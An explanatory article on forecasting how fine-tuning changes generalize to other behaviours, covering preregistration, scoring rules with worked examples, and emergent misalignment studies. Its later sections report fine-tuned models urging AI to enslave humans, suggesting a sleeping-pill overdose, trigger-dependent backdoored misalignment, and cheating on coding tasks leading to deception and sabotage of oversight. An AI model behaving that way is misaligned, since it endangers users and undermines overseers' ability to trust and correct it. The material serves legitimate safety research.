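# Scoring predictions of how fine-tuning and training changes will generalize

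## What it means to forecast the spillover of a training change

Training a language model on one narrow kind of material can change how it behaves on quite different material. Forecasting that change means predicting, before anyone runs the training, how the model will respond to prompts unlike those in the training data. The prediction must be precise enough that a later measurement could prove it wrong. Researchers have tested forecasts made by people, by language models and from measurements of a model's internals, mostly in 2025 and 2026.

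### How developers retrain a model

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of a word. Billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine those probabilities. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting the parameters a little at a time to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. The resulting model can continue almost any text but isn't yet a good assistant, so developers train it further on smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples.

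Any such further training is called fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a response, and the same procedure of small adjustments makes that response more probable after that prompt. The datasets can be tiny by the field's standards. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of forecasting questions from fine-tuning datasets of about 1,000 examples, and trained each model for three epochs, or full passes through its dataset.

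Adjusting every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory, and low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual way to reduce it. The parameters are stored in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves an original matrix W unchanged and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a "rank" of 16, meaning the thin matrices are 16 numbers wide, B and A together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. Chen and colleagues used this rank for most of their open models. A smaller correction does not necessarily have a narrower effect on behaviour. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compared LoRA with adjusting every parameter on one model and found that unsafe behaviour carried over to new subjects to much the same degree under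 either method.

Two other kinds of training come up less often in this work. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, these are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Chen and colleagues tested forecasts only for supervised fine-tuning, while Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) also covered preference training in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*.

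### Spillover, and what the experimenter does not know

Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned models on medical questions paired with unsafe answers. The models learned to give unsafe medical advice, but they also gave unsafe advice about do-it-yourself jobs, which the examples did not cover. That second change is spillover, a change in behaviour on prompts unlike those in the fine-tuning data. In this experiment, medical questions are "in-domain" and do-it-yourself questions are "out-of-domain".

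The extreme case is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly flawed data produces broadly harmful or deceptive behaviour. Data that doesn't look flawed can also have harmful side effects. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

In most of these experiments, the researchers make the training change themselves. Chen and colleagues, for example, wrote 1,000 business conversations in which the assistant enthusiastically supports a bad plan. They also mixed flawed examples into an ordinary collection of chats until these made up 10%, 25% or 50% of it. This is a planted training change, and it is convenient because the researchers know exactly what it contains.

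The experimenters know that they planted flattery about business plans, but they don't know the right answer to the forecasting question. To find out whether the model will also conceal its uncertainty, or argue for fewer checks on its own conduct, somebody has to train it and test it. The resulting measurement is noisy, because a model can answer the same question differently on different tries, and fine-tuning on harmless data also shifts its answers somewhat (benign drift).

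### What a checkable forecast has to fix

The prediction "this data may make the model worse" is very hard to get wrong. Chen and colleagues measure sixteen failure modes (kinds of bad behaviour such as sycophancy or deception). If each of sixteen tests independently had a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm, there would be a 56% chance of at least one false alarm even if the model had not changed, and the forecaster could cite it as confirmation.

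Here is the same worry as a complete forecast:

> Qwen3.5-9B is fine-tuned on the 1,000 examples of sycophantic business advice for three epochs, with LoRA at rank 16, a learning rate of 0.0001 and a batch size of 32. Before and after, the model answers the same 200 multiple-choice questions about deception, 20 times each. Each question has one answer that the answer key lists as deceptive, and the score is the share of the time the model picks it. There is a 30% probability that this share will rise by a statistically significant amount and by more than harmless fine-tuning would normally move it.

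The settings follow Chen and colleagues, and the 30% is invented for the illustration. (The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and the batch size sets how many examples go into one adjustment.)

A forecast has to specify the model, the dataset and the recipe because the outcome can depend on each. Mukherjee and colleagues found that when they updated only the last three layers of a model (layers are the successive stages of its computation), it could still learn the unsafe medical advice thoroughly while carrying less of it over to other subjects. A forecaster who didn't specify the recipe could therefore claim to be right whether the spillover was large or small.

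A forecast also needs to specify the behaviour and the test prompts, because "deception" in a four-option quiz and "deception" in a long conversation are different measurements. Chen and colleagues describe their own quiz as a proxy for the second. An answer key is enough to score multiple choice, but another language model often judges free-form answers using written instructions. The forecast should include those instructions and any rules for discarding data. In the experiments of Mukherjee and colleagues, the judge sorted responses into those that showed the behaviour, those that didn't and those that were gibberish, and the researchers excluded any evaluation with 25% or more gibberish. That rule seems sensible, but it would be much less so if someone picked the cut-off after seeing which models it removed.

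The threshold turns the measurement into a yes-or-no result, the outcome label. The last part is the number the forecaster commits to, which can be the probability of a "yes" or a predicted rate. It is easy to see how far off a predicted rate was. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) predicted how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 times per 100,000 responses, and the figure after release was 35.2. A scoring rule is a formula that compares forecasts with outcomes, and it can combine many such comparisons into one score.

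### Preregistration

Even a complete forecast is worth little if its author could have written or revised it after seeing the result. The standard remedy is preregistration, which comes from psychology and medicine. In *The Preregistration Revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017) describe it as committing to the steps of an analysis without knowing the outcomes, usually by posting the plan to an independent registry.

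Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after the fact than it was before. Nosek and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts that a treatment will "improve health", measures five health outcomes, sees one improve, and concludes that this was the relevant one. The researcher need not be dishonest, because people misremember what they expected and may believe they foresaw what happened.

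Choosing the test after seeing the results can also change a conclusion completely. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, discuss attempts to predict how widely a social media post will spread. A model can be right close to 100% of the time about whether a post will get at least ten re-posts, largely because so few posts do. When the model instead predicts the number of re-posts on the same data, it accounts for only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who had tried both tests would be tempted to publish the first.

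Hofman and colleagues also warn against adjusting a method until it fits the test data. If a researcher tests a model, finds the accuracy disappointing, adds a correction, retrains, and reports the better figure, that figure is no longer a reliable estimate of how the model will do on new cases. Their proposed template has researchers preregister twice, once before training and again before opening the test data.

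In their study of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release they improved their method and, on 20 April, filed new forecasts, leaving the list of behaviours, the scoring rule and the statistical tests unchanged. They first looked at the outcomes on 21 April, and then found two mistakes: a bug in their implementation of a rival method, and a mistyped baseline rate (74 incidents per 100,000 responses instead of 267.7). Both had made their own method look better. If the two methods were equally good, an advantage as large as the one they first calculated would arise by chance about 0.6% of the time, and one as large as the corrected advantage about 4.7% of the time. The second figure is still below the conventional 5% threshold, but the researchers say readers should not treat it as confirmatory, because they made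 the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The registration let readers see which changes the team made before looking at the outcomes and which they made after.

Some guarantees that predictions were made before the results were known are stronger than others. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) relies on timestamped files and their hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents, and acknowledges that these are local records that no third party verifies. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), on what models retain through their initial training, has its predictions in a public version history and lists each as passed, failed or unscoreable, which makes failures harder to hide. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee because its protocol was registered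 before the models it would test existed, so nobody could have seen the results beforehand.

*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that statistical inference can be valid without preregistration, and Nosek and colleagues concede that experiments have not yet shown preregistered work to be more reproducible. This objection to requiring registration seems partly right for forecasts of spillover. The outcome must not have been able to influence the forecast, and a registry is one way to show that. Benchmark designers can also show it by running all the fine-tuning first and withholding the results from the forecaster, as long as nobody keeps refining the forecaster against those results. Ledgerwood (2018), in *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, distinguishes registering a prediction from registering a plan of analysis.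 A spillover forecast needs both, because a stated probability of 30% has no definite meaning until the rule for deciding the outcome is also on record.

### Forecasting, estimating and explaining

Three rather different achievements go by the name of "predicting" what training does.

Forecasting here happens before training. The forecaster has the dataset, the current model and a description of the behaviour. Chen and colleagues set this task.

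Estimating happens once training has begun or finished, and it uses a measurement of the model itself. Mukherjee and colleagues show that if one knows how often a fine-tuned model gives unsafe medical advice, one can often estimate roughly how often it gives unsafe advice on other subjects. This could save a good deal of testing, but only after the unsafe model exists. Williams and colleagues' predictions "before release" also come well after training. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) falls between forecasting and estimating. In its worked example, Claude Opus 5 predicted the later loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of a training run from the early loss curve and the model's configuration. Its average error was 0.045, against 1.24 for repeating the last value seen. With only the early curve, its error was 0.58. The example illustrates how much a partial measurement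 and a few known settings can improve a prediction, though it covers a single run, and loss is a poor guide to whether a model will flatter or deceive.

Explaining means working out why a known result happened. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) characterises earlier research on unexpected generalization as explaining which behaviours emerge from the training data. Such explanations may well be correct, but an explanation built to fit a result isn't supported by fitting it. Support has to come from a forecast about a dataset that wasn't used to build the explanation, which measurement then confirms.

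### Why anyone wants such forecasts

One reason to forecast is that it can be faster than training. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that forecasting the effect of one dataset on a mid-sized model took 449 seconds on a single graphics processor, while LoRA fine-tuning took 2,519. Across the four cases it compared, forecasting was about four to ten times faster. The forecasts can be inaccurate, though. For a larger model, the same method predicted a rate of 23.2% for one behaviour, and training produced 63.4%. A single 42-minute fine-tuning run is also manageable, but the total time grows with the number of combinations of model and dataset. Chen and colleagues set aside part of their benchmark for building forecasters, with 12 models and 20 datasets. They ran only 154 of the 240 possible pairings because fine-tuning was the dominant cost.

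The other reason is safety. Developers now usually find bad effects of training by auditing the finished model, then train it again to remove them. Chen and colleagues worry that repeated rounds of this can fit the model to the particular tests that caught the problem, and might even teach it to hide the behaviour. Forecasting could let developers flag the dataset before training on it. They think this would matter most where AI systems run fine-tuning experiments on their own, with no person to catch a misaligned model afterwards. However, a developer who trusts a false alarm throws away good data, and Chen and colleagues do not yet consider forecasts reliable enough to guide the choice of training data in practice.

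## How forecasts are scored, with a worked example

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% probability that fine-tuning will make a model more deceptive, and it does. This doesn't show the forecast was bad, because events with a 30% probability happen about three times in ten. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together against their outcomes. Much of the method comes from weather forecasting, where people have argued about it for more than a century.

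An invented example makes the scores easier to compare. Researchers fine-tune a model on five datasets, one training run for each, and after every run they test four behaviours: sycophancy, deception, hallucination and power-seeking. That makes 20 yes-or-no outcomes, and the answer is "yes" in 4 of them. Two forecasters committed to their probabilities beforehand:

- Forecaster A gave 0.6 to the four cases that occurred and 0.1 to the other sixteen.
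- Forecaster B gave 0.9 to four cases, of which two occurred, and 0.1 to the other sixteen, of which two also occurred.

For comparison, a constant forecast gives 0.2 to everything.

### The Brier score and skill

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome:

> Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to case i, and yᵢ is 1 if the behaviour appeared and 0 if it didn't. Perfect forecasts score 0, and forecasts that are certain and wrong every time score 1. (The original version, which Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed for rain forecasts, runs from 0 to 2 because it counts the error on "rain" and the error on "no rain" separately.)

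Under the constant forecast, the squared error is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 for each of the four occurrences and 0.2² = 0.04 for each of the sixteen non-occurrences. The total is 3.2, so the score is 3.2/20 = 0.16. Forecaster A has a squared error of 0.16 on four forecasts and 0.01 on the other sixteen, and scores 0.04. Forecaster B has a squared error of 0.01 on sixteen forecasts and 0.81 on the other four, and scores 0.17. B found half of the real cases but still scored slightly worse than the constant forecast, which uses only how common they were.

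The squaring matters. Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to state something other than what they believed. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but states q, the expected score is

> p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

which is lowest when q equals p. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, put it in terms of honesty: the forecaster gets the best expected score by issuing the distribution she believes in, and any other forecast does worse. Plain absolute error lacks the property. A forecaster who believes 30% would expect an absolute error of 0.42 from saying so and only 0.30 from saying zero.

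A raw Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing how common the behaviour is. If a behaviour appears with frequency b, always forecasting b scores b(1 − b). That is 0.16 at a frequency of 20% but about 0.02 at 2%, so an impressive-looking 0.02 may reflect nothing more than a rare behaviour. The usual correction is a skill score, which measures the improvement over some reference forecast:

> Skill = 1 − Brier / Brier of the reference

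A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 matches the reference, and a negative number is worse. Against the constant 0.2, A's skill is 0.75 and B's is −0.06. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists, warns that the skill score is unstable on small samples and is no longer strictly proper. The constant also has a slightly unfair advantage here, since nobody knew in advance that exactly 20% of cases would occur. Brier made this point about his own example, in which it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A constant forecast of 0.3 scores 0.42 on his scale, while 0.2, a plausible guess from past weather, scores 0.44.

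### Ranking and accuracy

A developer with fifty candidate datasets may only want to know which ones to inspect first. For that purpose the order of the forecasts matters more than the exact probabilities, and AUROC measures the order. Take every possible pair of one case that occurred and one that didn't. Then

> AUROC = (pairs where the case that occurred got the higher forecast + half the tied pairs) / all pairs

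The example has 4 × 16 = 64 pairs, and a win counts as 1 point and a tie as half a point. Each of B's two successes beats fourteen non-occurrences and ties with two, for 15 points. Each of B's two misses ties with fourteen and loses to two, for 7 points. The total is 44 points, so B scores 44/64 = 0.69. Forecaster A gets every pair right and scores 1, while the constant forecast ties every pair and scores 0.5.

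AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, not their size. B would still have scored 0.69 with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. The Joint Working Group calls AUROC a measure of potential usefulness, because a forecaster who ranks cases well can often learn to state better probabilities.

Accuracy is the most familiar score and probably the most misleading one here. It converts each forecast into a yes or a no, typically at a cut-off of 0.5, and gives the share that are right. B gets 16 of 20 right, or 80%, but so would someone who always says "no". This is a practical problem for spillover forecasts because only about 22% of cases in Chen and colleagues' test set are positive, so always saying "no" is right about 78% of the time.

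Balanced accuracy removes that advantage by giving the two kinds of case equal weight:

> Balanced accuracy = ½ (share of occurrences forecast "yes" + share of non-occurrences forecast "no")

B's balanced accuracy is ½ (2/4 + 14/16) = 69%, and always saying "no" scores 50%. B's figure matches its AUROC because B used only two different probabilities. Chen and colleagues get the same effect by resampling their test cases until half are positive, and they choose the cut-off on separate data. Balanced accuracy still doesn't reflect how confident each forecast was. It also weights mistakes in a way the developer might not agree with. In the example, one missed case counts as much as four false alarms.

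### Calibration

Calibration concerns whether events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. To measure it, sort the forecasts into groups (or "bins") with similar probabilities and compare each group's average forecast with the frequency observed. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

> ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |average forecast in group k − observed frequency in group k|

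where nₖ is the number of forecasts in group k. B's four forecasts of 0.9 came true half the time, a gap of 0.4. The sixteen forecasts of 0.1 came true 12.5% of the time, a gap of 0.025. Weighted by group size, the error is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.10.

The constant forecast has a calibration error of zero, because it was 20% and 20% of the outcomes occurred. Forecaster A has the largest error of the three, 0.16, because everything A rated at 0.6 happened and nothing A rated at 0.1 did, so A's probabilities should have been closer to 1 and 0. A developer would still prefer A's forecasts, because they distinguish the outcomes that occurred from those that didn't. Calibration error ignores this, so it is of little use alone. It also depends on how the researcher groups the forecasts, and a group of four can show a large gap by luck.

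| Forecast | Brier | Skill against constant 0.2 | AUROC | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.50 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| Always "no" (0) | 0.20 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 80% | 50% | 0.20 |
| Forecaster A | 0.04 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 0.16 |
| Forecaster B | 0.17 | −0.06 | 0.69 | 80% | 69% | 0.10 |

It may look odd that B ranks cases better than chance and yet loses to a constant. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) sets out a way of splitting the score, due to Murphy (1973), that accounts for it:

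> Brier = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is calculated like the calibration error, but with the gaps squared. Resolution measures how far each group's frequency lies from the overall frequency, so it is the credit for telling cases apart. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), the score of the constant forecast. For B the sum is 0.0325 − 0.0225 + 0.16 = 0.17. B had real information, which improved its score by 0.0225, but overconfidence worsened the score by 0.0325. If B had said 0.5 and 0.125 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, its Brier score would have been 0.1375, better than the constant forecast's, with the same AUROC. B would need a record of earlier forecasts to make that correction fairly, because choosing the new numbers from these 20 outcomes would fit the forecast to the test.

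### Forecasts of rates

Some forecasts give a rate, such as "15% of answers will be unsafe". The basic score for these is the root mean squared error:

> RMSE = √( (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − rᵢ)² )

where fᵢ is the forecast rate and rᵢ the measured one. The result is in the same units as the rates, which makes it easy to read. It rewards closeness and penalises large errors heavily, with one error of 20 percentage points counting as much as four errors of 10. The Joint Working Group notes that this may encourage cautious forecasts.

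RMSE has a serious weakness for rare behaviours because it measures absolute rather than proportional error. Williams and colleagues' forecast about GPT-5.4's browser use was too low by a factor of about twenty, but the difference between the predicted and actual rates was only 0.03 percentage points. That difference would be negligible in an average that included more common behaviours. Comparing the logarithms of the rates would make the error clear.

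Rank correlation measures only whether the forecasts put the cases in the right order. Rank the forecasts and the measured rates separately, let dᵢ be the difference between the two ranks of case i, and, if there are no ties,

> Rank correlation = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (N(N² − 1))

It runs from −1 for exactly the reverse order to 1 for exactly the right one. The last common score, R², compares the squared errors with those of someone who predicts the average measured rate r̄ every time:

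> R² = 1 − Σ (rᵢ − fᵢ)² / Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

This is a skill score with the average as its reference.

These scores can differ greatly for the same forecasts. Suppose four datasets lead to unsafe answers at rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 30%, and a forecaster predicts 25%, 30%, 35% and 50%. The forecasts put the datasets in the right order, so the rank correlation is 1. Every forecast is 20 points too high, so the RMSE is 20 points, and R² is 1 − 1600/350, or about −3.6. Predicting the actual average of 15% for all four would have given an RMSE of 9.4 points and an R² of 0.

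Researchers also use "R²" for the square of the ordinary correlation coefficient, which ignores any constant offset and would be 1 in this example. A paper that reports R² needs to state which definition it uses and whether the score comes from new cases or from the cases used to fit the curve. The second point matters for probit-linear fits, which relate behaviour in one domain to behaviour in another by drawing a straight line through rescaled rates.

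### What a forecast has to beat

Every skill score depends on the choice of reference, and a weak reference makes any method look good. Always saying 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25, which is a very low bar. On test cases of which 22% are positive, always saying 0.22 would score about 0.17. A method for forecasting spillover should beat at least these four references:

- No change. The model behaves after training as it did before. For a rate, this means forecasting the rate measured before training, and for a yes-or-no outcome it means always saying "no".
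- The behaviour's base rate. This is how often the behaviour appeared across earlier training runs, whatever the dataset.
- The outcome in other models trained on the same data. Chen and colleagues, for example, take a majority vote among models outside their test set, and fall back on a base rate where no such model exists.
- A forecast that ignores the training data. It can use everything else, including the behaviour's base rate and how often the model already misbehaves before training.

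Forecasts based only on each behaviour's base rate can be hard to beat. Suppose that all four positive outcomes in the example were sycophancy, so it appeared after four of the five runs and the other three behaviours never appeared. A forecaster who had learned these frequencies from earlier runs would give sycophancy 0.8 and the other behaviours 0 for every dataset. The Brier score would be (4 × 0.04 + 0.64)/20 = 0.04, the same as A's, and the AUROC would be 0.97. Yet this forecaster never looked at a dataset, so they couldn't tell a developer which of two datasets was safer.

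In meteorology, Hamill and Juras (2006) warn in *Measuring forecast skill* that when an event's frequency varies among the pooled cases, the usual scores may show a different skill from the one expected. For example, a forecaster can get credit for knowing that some places are rainier than others. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, a forecast that uses only each behaviour's base rate has an AUROC of 0.713 across all cases, but exactly 0.5 when datasets are compared within one behaviour. Forecasters who claim to detect danger from the data should therefore report the within-behaviour AUROC too.

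Unlike the other references, outcomes in other models are available only after somebody has trained those models. A forecaster who only matches this reference, but does so without training any models, might still be very useful.

### Why 20 forecasts are not 20 trials

Forecaster A beat the constant by 0.12 on the Brier score. That margin could be luck, depending on how much independent evidence the 20 forecasts contain. Each run accounts for four forecasts, which share a dataset, the random variation in one training process and the resulting model. If the data makes the model generally worse, several behaviours will probably appear together.

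In the extreme case, all four positive outcomes came from a single run. The constant forecast's squared error exceeds A's by 0.48 for each of the four positive outcomes and by 0.03 for each of the other sixteen cases, an average of 0.12. Treating the 20 differences as independent gives a standard error of 0.041 and a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.20, so A looks clearly better.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two sets of scores when the cases come in related groups, or clusters:

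> Standard error = (1/N) √( Σ over clusters (Σ within the cluster (d − average d))² )

The clustered formula adds up the deviations within each run before squaring them, so it accounts for luck shared within a run, which the ordinary formula treats as independent. With runs as the clusters, the standard error doubles to 0.080 and the interval becomes −0.04 to 0.28. The interval now includes zero, even though A ranked every case correctly. It is probably still too narrow, because the formula works best with many clusters and there are only five.

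Miller developed the method for tests in which many questions share a passage of text. On the reading test DROP, the standard error for Anthropic models was 1.34 points with clustering and 0.44 without. On RACE-H, another reading test, the figures were 0.51 and 0.46, so the size of the correction depends on how alike the related cases are.

The bootstrap is a common alternative to a formula. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the original cases, allowing repeats, recalculates the score, and does this thousands of times to see how much it varies. The researcher should draw whole runs, keeping each run's four forecasts together, because drawing individual forecasts would repeat the same mistake. In the extreme case above, about 33% of samples of whole runs would leave out the one harmful run and contain no positive outcome, compared with about 1% when drawing forecasts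 individually. The higher figure fairly reflects how much the result depends on one dataset.

The same issue affects published error bars. Chen and colleagues have 426 test cases from 27 pairings of a model with a dataset, but they calculated the error bars on their forecasters' scores by resampling the cases individually, which probably makes the error bars too small. In a separate experiment, they audited fine-tuned models through 1,500 conversations covering 15 failure modes, and there they did recalculate the intervals by resampling whole failure modes. The intervals became 2.6 to 3.3 times as wide, and none of the measured differences from the original model could then be distinguished from zero.

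Resampling runs is enough when each dataset has only one run. If researchers train ten models on one dataset, the ten runs share that dataset's peculiarities, so a claim about how the forecaster will do on new datasets requires resampling datasets. Testing more behaviours after each run adds forecasts with little effort but does little to narrow the resulting confidence interval. For example, Chen and colleagues' 426 cases draw on nine test datasets.

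## Emergent misalignment, a result researchers did not expect

The best-known case of spillover is an effect that researchers found by accident in a February 2025 experiment. Other groups have since repeated it with many models and datasets. A reasonable person would have predicted the results poorly, and the results depend heavily on how they are measured.

### The insecure code experiment

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* recounts how the work began at Truthful AI, a Berkeley nonprofit that was studying how much language models can report about themselves. The researchers had fine-tuned a model on examples of risky choices, such as preferring a 50% chance of $100 to a guaranteed $50. The model then described its own decision-making as "bold", although the training data contained no such description.

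Next, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues assembled 6,000 requests for code and paired each with an answer that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the examples pointed out the flaws. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind most versions of ChatGPT at the time, on these examples. As expected, it learned to write insecure code. When the researchers asked it to rate the security of that code out of 100, it answered 15. They then asked it to rate its own alignment, and it answered 40.

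This made the researchers wonder whether the model was misaligned, so they asked it questions unrelated to programming. It refused to give a recipe for napalm. But when they asked for its philosophical thoughts, it replied that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a large dose of sleeping pills to a user who was bored. It gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on a selection of such questions, and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never gave harmful answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and smaller model, showed the effect less often, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when the question asked for code.

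### What the control datasets ruled out

The team built datasets and comparison models to test several ordinary explanations for the result. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes the main ones.

The researchers also trained a model on the same requests with secure answers, and it showed no misalignment, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. In another dataset they kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for educational purposes, such as a computer security class. That model showed no misalignment either, which means the insecure code did not cause the effect by itself. Evans took this to mean that intention matters. A more cautious reading is that the effect depends on the request and the answer together, so a forecaster who looks only at the answers will miss something important.

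The team also tested whether the training had only made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. They compared it with a "jailbroken" model, which had been fine-tuned to comply with such requests. The insecure-code model refused far more often than the jailbroken one, yet it gave worse answers in several tests, including free-form questions and a test of deception.

The team also showed that the quantity and variety of the data mattered, since 500 distinct examples produced little misalignment. Training on numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, had a similar effect, so code wasn't essential. When the insecure answers appeared in training only after a particular trigger, the model was misaligned only when that trigger was present.

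These controls narrow down the cause without identifying it. Evans and Betley's team said themselves that they had no full explanation.

### What the survey of experts shows

Before releasing the paper, the team asked AI safety researchers to judge how surprising or expected each result was in a long list of possible experimental results. Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025) reproduces Evans's description of the survey. The list included the real results alongside other plausible experiments and outcomes. Respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

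Evans describes ratings of surprise and mentions no probabilities. Neither Boing Boing nor The Decoder gives the number of respondents.

Mixing the real results into a list was a good idea because it left less room for hindsight bias than asking "would you have expected this?" after an announcement. Reports of surprise are still much weaker evidence than scored forecasts. One respondent might call a 20% outcome highly surprising while another reserves the phrase for 1% outcomes, and no scoring rule can be applied to either answer. Even if a respondent had given a real result a definite low probability, that wouldn't necessarily have been a mistake. Suppose one of 20 possible results on a list is real, and a respondent gives each a 5% probability. The real result will surprise this respondent, but their Brier score across the list is 0.0475, the same score a perfectly calibrated constant forecast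 would get.

The survey also has a selection problem, since the team asked about this experiment because it had already surprised them. If a laboratory ran fifty fine-tuning experiments and surveyed experts only about the strangest one, the experts would look like bad forecasters even if they would have predicted the other forty-nine well. The respondents might also have been good at ranking datasets by risk. Someone surprised by the insecure-code result could still have correctly said that insecure code was a riskier dataset than secure code.

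So the survey is decent evidence that few safety researchers expected this outcome in early 2025, but it doesn't show how accurate their forecasts would have been on a typical dataset.

### Bad advice has the same effect

Replications soon showed that training data other than code could also produce the effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) wanted models that were easier to study. The best open model from the original work, a version of Qwen specialised for code, gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time. They created three new datasets, of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up extreme sports. An ordinary Qwen model of the same size, fine-tuned on these datasets, gave misaligned answers between 18% and 39% of the time and incoherent ones less than 1% of the time.

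The effect appeared in all nine of the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models tested, though Gemma was harder to misalign. It also appeared with both full fine-tuning and a single rank-1 LoRA adapter. In the extreme-sports model, 90% of the misaligned answers had nothing to do with sport, so the misalignment extended beyond the topic of the training data.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI ran a broader replication, reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight domains: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question they produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers from any domain, but not after training on correct ones. They used a stricter judge than the original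 team and checked samples by hand.

The researchers repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o without safety training. Before fine-tuning, this version already scored 7% on their misalignment measure because of misaligned answers in a few narrow areas, such as replies to vulnerable users. Fine-tuning on wrong advice made it about as broadly misaligned as it made the ordinary version, so the effect can't come only from undoing safety training.

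Reinforcement learning was a more demanding test because the model receives only a score. In the earlier experiments, the model had copied answers that another model wrote under instructions to be wrong, and those answers might have carried many small traces of the instructions. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons before answering, for inaccurate responses, and in many domains it still became misaligned. They suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the original model already represents something like it.

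Training on real coding tasks in which the model had cheated to pass did not produce broad misalignment, though it did increase deception and sabotage of oversight.

### Harmless data can have the effect too

Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, noticed that misaligned models trained on medical disinformation, lies or cheating all tended to prefer art and music that most people dislike. He guessed that training a model on unpopular tastes might also make it misaligned, so he fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on expressions of such tastes. The data contained nothing harmful. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reprints one example, which expresses a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to the original evaluation questions 15.9% of the time, and training on a control dataset of popular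 tastes produced a notably lower rate.

A reader then proposed, half-jokingly, testing whether any junk data would cause emergent misalignment. The resulting dataset contained correct, harmless answers that all involved excrement, and fine-tuning on it also caused emergent misalignment.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, repeated both experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, as part of an argument that research on human-like misbehaviour in AI needs stronger evidence. They trained it on either 5,000 examples of unpopular taste or 200 of the scatological examples, then collected 150 answers to each of eight questions. After training on unpopular taste, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88%) were misaligned, compared with 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) after the scatological training. They compare these rates with the 4.01% another group measured after training on deliberately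 misaligned code.

Gupta and colleagues call these rates a baseline for harmless changes in the data, against which claims of emergent misalignment should be compared. That seems right in principle, but they report no rate for Llama before fine-tuning, so some of the 5.88% may predate it. Eight questions is also a small sample, however many answers each one gets.

The rates also depend heavily on the judge. In the usual procedure, a language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and scores below 30 count as misaligned. When Gupta and colleagues varied only the judge, the way they read its scores, and whether borderline scores counted, the rate for the same answers from the aesthetic experiment ranged from 3.72% to 12.87%. The judge's standard instructions also include a statement that the researcher is worried the model might be harmful, which may make the judge more likely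 to find harm.

*We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (2026) describes another way a judge can apply the label too readily. A small Qwen model trained on fantasy stories answered a question about scuba diving with rambling fiction, and models trained on database queries replied to people with database queries. The usual judge marked many such answers as misaligned. When instructed to ignore the style of the training data, it found much less misalignment, and only traces for the finance and fiction datasets.

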